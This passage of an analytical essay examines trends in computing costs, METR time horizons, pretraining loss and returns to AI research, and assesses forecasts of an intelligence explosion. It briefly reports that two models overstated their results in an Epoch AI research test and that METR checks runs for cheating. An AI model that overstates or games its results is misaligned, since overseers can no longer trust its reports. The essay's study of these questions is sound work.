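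"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) defines research productivity as the percentage growth in transistors per chip divided by the effective number of researchers. The paper treats growth as steady at about 35% a year. The effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If researchers had stayed as productive as in 1971, the number of transistors per chip would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

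The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. The narrowest measure gives a factor of 8 and the broadest gives 26. Counting only Intel's spending gives 347, but this is a poor measure because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The work each doubling needs, divided by the work the previous one needed, is k. It is 1.10 on the narrowest measure, 1.16 on the broadest and 1.31 for Intel alone, compared with 1.14 in the main estimate. All of these are far below 2, the value at which Yudkowsky's sum stops being finite.

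The estimated fall in productivity also depends on how much effort researchers duplicate. If twice as many researchers produce only 68% more research, because some of them work on the same problems, productivity fell about ninefold instead of 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledged that they could have missed some research from the early years, which would exaggerate the rise in research. Some of the newer research went into saving energy, which transistor counts don't measure, so the fall in productivity looks steeper than it was.

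Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises the more basic objection that exponential growth is an odd standard. After 25 doublings since the early 1970s, chips are about 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined. Measured by transistors added to a chip, each researcher has become far more productive.

Bloom and colleagues partly anticipated this when they wrote that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their proportional measure is the right one for the singularity, since Yudkowsky and Solomonoff both assumed a fixed amount of work per doubling. The blog Nintil points out that the study calculates what is needed to keep up the same yearly progress and doesn't test whether progress has slowed. It adds that a later study applied the method outside the United States and got a similar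 result.

### How well constant-rate forecasts do

Moore's law might be a lucky case that people remember because it lasted. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested constant rates more generally, using the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For each past year, it fitted several rules to the data up to then and compared their forecasts with the costs that followed.

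The rules compared included a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed the latter in 1936. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For a typical technology, forecasts from either rule were off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

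The two rules performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production. If production doubles every two years, costs fall by 10.6% a year, and both rules fit. If production then takes four years to double, Wright's law predicts a fall of only 5.4% a year, while Moore's still predicts 10.6%. Past data therefore can't easily show whether progress depends on time or on accumulated work, which is the difference between Vinge's constant and Yudkowsky's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two rules' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction.

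Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with a permanent effect. This model gave better forecasts on average than assuming that costs return to a fixed line. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, by contrast, Kurzweil wrote that the economy "snaps back" after each recession to where it would have been.

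For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ comes from the accumulated shocks. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true average rate, and it eventually dominates if the forecaster looks far enough ahead. The table applies the formula to three kinds of hardware, using all the years of data that Farmer and Lafond had for each.

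| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical error after 10 years | Typical error after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 2.4-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Memory chips | 37 | 36% | 4.1-fold | 8.9-fold |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 3.8-fold | 8.8-fold |

These errors are larger than the typical ones from 2013 because fast-improving technologies also have larger shocks. They are still small compared with the progress, since a cost that falls by 39% a year falls about 20,000-fold in twenty years. At that rate, a fourfold error shifts the date by less than three years. The error figures are somewhat too low because good and bad years tend to come in runs, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

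The study covers only technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Coal costs about as much as it did in 1890, after inflation. A constant rate is thus a good guess only for a technology that already has a record of steady improvement. Farmer and Lafond also suggest that a constant rate may describe computing well only over 50 years or less, because studies of longer periods found that progress had sped up.

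### The hardware forecasts in 2026

Kurzweil and Moravec both forecast how much computing $1,000 would buy in the 2020s. Epoch AI calculates how much computing AI chips provide per dollar from sales, prices and technical specifications. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it operates on, to compare chips that use different number formats. By the end of 2025, the average chip sold provided about 1.4 × 10¹² of these bit-operations per second for each dollar. Dividing by 16 gives roughly 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers for $1,000.

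The next table compares several chips with Moravec's target for the brain, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and with the 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2026. Epoch AI prices the H200, an Nvidia chip for data centres, at $26,000 and lists its speed with 32-bit numbers. The RTX 5090, an Nvidia graphics card for gamers, went on sale for $1,999 in 2025.

| Chip and number format | Operations per second for $1,000 | Share of Moravec's target | Shortfall from Kurzweil's formula |
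|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, 16-bit | 9 × 10¹³ | 90% | 1,300-fold |
| Google TPU v6e, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 230% | 490-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, 32-bit | 5 × 10¹³ | 50% | 2,100-fold |
| Nvidia H200, 32-bit | 2.6 × 10¹² | 3% | 43,000-fold |

All the figures are theoretical peaks, and real programs run more slowly. Those for data-centre chips also leave out the rest of the computer. The comparison with Nvidia favours Google's chip because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit.

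Moravec forecast in 1998 that $1,000 would buy his target in the 2020s. With 16-bit numbers, which are adequate for much of the image processing he based the target on, the average chip had almost reached it by the end of 2025. If prices kept to their recent trend, the average chip passed it during 2026. This comparison favors his forecast, because he counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, which can do things that an AI chip does poorly. But even with longer numbers, the gamers' card is only one doubling short of the target, and several years of the decade remain. His hardware forecast has turned out well, although this doesn't show whether he was right about how much computing a brain does.

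The Extropian FAQ's forecast that one engineer's pay would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2030 has also held up well. If its figure of 10¹⁷ bits per second is comparable with Epoch AI's bit-operations, about $71,000 worth of average AI chips provided that much computing by the end of 2025.

Kurzweil's formula is wrong by a factor of about 1,300 for the average chip. If his $1,000 was in dollars of 2000, adjusting for inflation roughly halves the factor, to about 650. Using a different number format would not close the gap either. We can find out how much of the error comes from the acceleration he assumed by starting from his value for 2000, 2.5 × 10⁹, and applying constant doubling times instead.

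| Growth from 2000 to the start of 2026 | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Compared with the average AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1,300 times too high |
| Doubling every 1.2 years, his rate for 2000 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 90 times too high |
| Doubling every 18 months | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 times too high |
| Doubling every two years | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 times too low |

The acceleration accounts for a factor of about 14, and the remaining factor of 90 comes from a starting rate that was already too fast. Either of the popular versions of Moore's law would have been far more accurate. Their errors are close to the roughly fivefold error that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for transistors over 26 years.

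The growth that did occur has averaged one doubling every 1.7 years since 2000. Epoch AI finds the same doubling time for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, and its *Trends in AI* still gave that figure in November 2026. During those three years, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

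Part of the improvement in raw speed comes from using fewer bits for each number. Epoch AI reports that the basic operations per second of AI chips rose by only about 20% a year, and that the rest of the improvement came from special circuits for neural networks and shorter number formats. Going from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4 can double the number of operations three times, but few further halvings are possible. The bit-operations measure mostly corrects for this, so the 1.7-year doubling does not depend on ever shorter numbers.

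Kurzweil expected that in 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. At the end of 2025, that much 16-bit computing cost about $110,000. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the price will fall to $1,000 in about 2037. Epoch AI's range of doubling times gives dates from 2035 to 2042.

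## The pace of AI progress since 2019

Moravec and Kurzweil used the price of computing to estimate when machines could match the brain. AI systems now do enough useful work for researchers to measure their abilities directly. The best-known measure has grown exponentially since 2019, and its doubling time has shortened from about seven months to less than four.

### How METR measures a time horizon

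METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). AI systems were reaching the top scores on ordinary tests too quickly for anyone to compare models released years apart. METR therefore rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

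1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

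OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. These figures give a β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. The curve averages over very different tasks. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

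A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human contractors, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for two hours. The contractors start each task without knowing the project, so an experienced employee would often be faster. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack.

### From seven months to less than four

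The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. *METR Time Horizons* reports METR's later estimate for recent models. METR's latest report is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) gives its main figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

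| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | Original paper |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2024 and 2025 | 3.5 months | 11-fold | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Up to November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | Kinniment and colleagues |

The estimates for 2024 and 2025 differ partly because the later one includes newer models and more tasks. Both show faster growth than the original trend.

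According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This figure is very uncertain because most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. METR's earlier tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the current pace.

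In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so progress was near the fast end of her range.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that differences between contractors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better contractors, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

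The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Models could therefore have progressed quickly from two-minute to 30-minute tasks without improving any faster than before.

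This can't explain the growth since August 2025, when the horizon was already above two hours. The increase from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to a 40-hour week is a little over four doublings in 15 months, or one every 3.7 months. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have reached only about 11 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the gap is large.

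### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on a different measure, pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, which is called pretraining. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that follows. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in the models' training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, the usual unit, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about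 2% a year at first and 17% a year afterwards.

Standard scaling laws predicted a slowdown instead. They have the form L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used for training, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. If C grows at a constant percentage rate g, loss falls at the rate αg(L − E), which declines as L approaches E. For loss to fall seven times as fast, g must therefore rise at least sevenfold, unless better algorithms or data have the same effect as more computing power. If C had been growing threefold a year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 2,000-fold a year.

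More likely, pretraining had progressed unusually slowly before 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before they answer.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, it makes more sense to average over the whole period. Loss has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year since late 2022, about twice the earlier rate. A catch-up of this kind would soon end, so the loss of models released in 2027 should show whether gw is right.

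The data may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small sample. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the new method would hide some of the progress before 2026 if OpenAI did not correct for it.

### Which inputs can keep growing

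Developers improve AI by spending more money, getting more computing power per dollar, employing more researchers, and finding better algorithms and data. Growth in spending is closest to its limit. According to estimates summarized by Windfall Trust, the five largest builders of data centres will double their spending in 2026, to about $755 billion, and raise it by 44% in 2027. If spending instead kept doubling every year, it would reach about $12 trillion in 2030, more than a third of annual US economic output. Spending therefore can't keep doubling every year until 2030 unless AI greatly enlarges the economy first.

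Chips provide about 50% more computing power per dollar each year. Together with the growth in spending, this would triple the computing power these companies buy in 2026, but only roughly double it in 2027. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) found that the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the recent pace to last only until 2026, when AI companies would complete their first one-gigawatt campuses.

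The same comment predicted that reinforcement learning would provide only a temporary boost. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so developers could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power until it matched the amount used for pretraining. If reinforcement learning starts with 1% of pretraining's computing power and grows tenfold a year while pretraining grows threefold, it catches up in just under four years. After that, it can grow no faster than the total. According to the comment, some models had almost reached this point by 2025, but METR found no slowdown in the time horizon by November 2026.

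The supply of human researchers grows slowly, because each one needs years of training. A company can double its staff by hiring from universities and competitors, but the whole field can't expand that way for long. The supply of text is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can still choose and prepare text better, or have AI produce more of it.

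Better data have contributed more than better models, at least in small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total improvement is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiments used far less computing power than the leading models do, and some improvements only help at large scale.

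Better algorithms and data are the only inputs to AI progress whose growth has no obvious limit before 2030. They are also the inputs that AI could produce itself.

### How the yardstick changes the curve

In Felten's chess example, programs' ratings rose almost in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. Measures of modern AI also diverge. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

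*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss data and also noted that loss leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage. Capability scores have other problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, did not speed up in 2026 as OpenAI's loss data did. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

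Measured progress also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on some measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML, a set of coding problems that allows only five attempts and no external tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI score of 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable leads 167 to 164.

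None of these scales has a natural unit of intelligence. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. Developers also train models on material that resembles popular tests. The 2024 acceleration appears in both ECI and the time horizon, but according to the post, both could contain the same measurement error.

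Felten's argument against an intelligence explosion depends on the choice of scale. In a post for Princeton CITP, he supposed that designing machines is like chess, and that intelligence, I, therefore improves at a rate proportional to log I. Intelligence would then grow like t log t, where t is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

Chess ratings are logarithmic. If Felten's measure of intelligence, I, is also logarithmic, and S = exp(I) represents the odds of beating a fixed opponent, his equation dI/dt = ln I becomes dS/dt = S ln(ln S). The percentage growth rate of S keeps rising, so the same progress is slightly faster than exponential when measured by S. Neither version gives a finite-time singularity, but someone who looked at only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

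Test scores and loss are therefore poor guides to whether AI can speed up its own development. To judge that, we need to know how much AI contributes to research.

### How much AI research AI does

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated how often OpenAI's agents complete the research tasks employees give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

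These figures suggest that the agents' 50% time horizon at OpenAI is a little under three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds an even larger gap. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for real work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

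The gap is real, but 80% success is a difficult standard for real work. Suppose that 15% of employees' requests are impossible because they are based on a mistake. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. With a curve as shallow as GPT-5's, this alone would cut the 80% horizon by more than four fifths. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Such tasks affect the 50% horizon much less, so the gap between three and 40 hours is better evidence that METR's tasks are easier than real research.

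AI does worst when research requires judgement or new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still did not fully solve the problem.

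METR saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design evaluations for its own research. Faisal reports that METR found none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model had improved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline in a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

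AI can still speed up research if people supply the judgement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. If such tasks made up 60% of a research project and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

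METR also studied AI research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic had METR remove some of the evidence from the public version.

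nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that continued into late 2026, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the same change in training arriving later. Nobody credited AI agents with the change in 2024, because they were not yet good enough to have caused it.

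If a better training method caused Anthropic's acceleration, its progress should continue at the new rate, but if AI agents caused it, progress should speed up further as the agents improve. One change in speed isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though nostalgebraist's comparison with OpenAI is a good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

### Estimates of r for AI software

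If AI takes over software research, progress keeps accelerating as long as r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and research output grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how quickly the computing power needed for a given result falls, by the growth rate of research inputs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

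Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) applied this approach to several kinds of software, estimating an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

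Progress would look very different across that range. If the first doubling of software efficiency after AI takes over takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 months with an r of 3.6, and into about four and a half years with an r of 1.2. With an r of 0.4, the second doubling would take almost three times as long as the first, and progress would keep slowing down.

The estimates may also be too high because of how companies measure efficiency. Some algorithms help more in larger training runs, and training runs have grown quickly. These algorithms would help less if AI had to improve software without more computing power. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. This looks like a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, but the gain is only 2.5-fold when the 2026 algorithms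 are tested with the 10²⁵ operations the company used in 2025.

If the company tripled its research effort that year, the first figure gives an r of 1.1 and the second gives 0.83. Davidson considers this correction small, but in that case it determines whether the model predicts an explosion. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed for a better estimate.

Limited computing power could hold back research itself. Researchers test most ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. If research output is proportional to the square root of the product of computing power and the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers with the same computing power get only ten times as much done. Under that assumption, the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power and nobody can find a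 cheaper substitute, adding researchers eventually stops increasing output.

Data from the leading laboratories don't show which case is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that researchers could largely replace computing power under one set of assumptions but hardly at all under another, which accounts for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. With more researchers, laboratories could still choose better experiments or find ways to learn from smaller ones, but nobody knows how much that would help.

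### Forecasts in which doubling times shrink

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. In one version of the forecasting model behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

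An infinite time horizon makes more sense than an infinite population. The measure compares AI with people, so a model that does at least as well as people on tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, even though its intelligence is finite. The forecasters also argued that tasks beyond a certain length require few new skills. A model that can plan and correct its mistakes for a year may not need to learn much more to work for two years. Fithian's results don't show this yet, since difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length above 30 minutes, but METR has few very long tasks to test it on.

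In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized the model partly because the starting horizon has no effect on when the curve becomes infinite. The date depends only on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly later doublings shorten, so an AI system with a starting horizon of one second would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one starting at one hour.

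METR's data can't yet show whether doubling times are constant or shrinking. Four doublings that take 4.2, 3.8, 3.4 and 3.1 months average 3.6 months, the same as METR's current estimate. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and shows how the forecasts diverge.

| Time for each doubling | One work year (2,000 hours) | One career (80,000 hours) | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
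| 7 months | March 2030 | April 2033 | Never |
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | March 2030 | Never |
| 2.8 months, then 10% less each time | December 2027 | June 2028 | March 2029 |

The early predictions in *AI 2027* were too fast. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the scenario's curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes in August. At one doubling every 3.6 months from there, the horizon would have reached four hours in about July 2026. Another commenter noted that the scenario had AI scoring 85% on a popular coding test in August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

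In December 2025, the forecasters released a new model that forecasts full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, mainly because they expected less help from AI before then. Naam says their later updates still project a singularity fairly soon. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic put progress several months ahead of the original scenario, while Naam calculates that the scenario's figure for the length of real tasks AI can do is more than a hundred times too high. Both could be right, because a company's research can speed up even if its agents fail at most long tasks and people have to step in.

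Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated r, expects progress to take longer. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI still lacks several abilities most jobs require, and that gaining earlier abilities took large increases in computing power.

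On this view, progress depends on how long computing power can keep growing quickly. If training runs grow fourfold a year until the end of 2030 and by 50% a year after that, they will be a thousand times as large as today's in 2034 but not a million times as large until 2051. Better algorithms would make both dates earlier. Erdil's median falls between them. It is compatible with today's progress being real and requires only that the inputs behind that progress grow more slowly after 2030.
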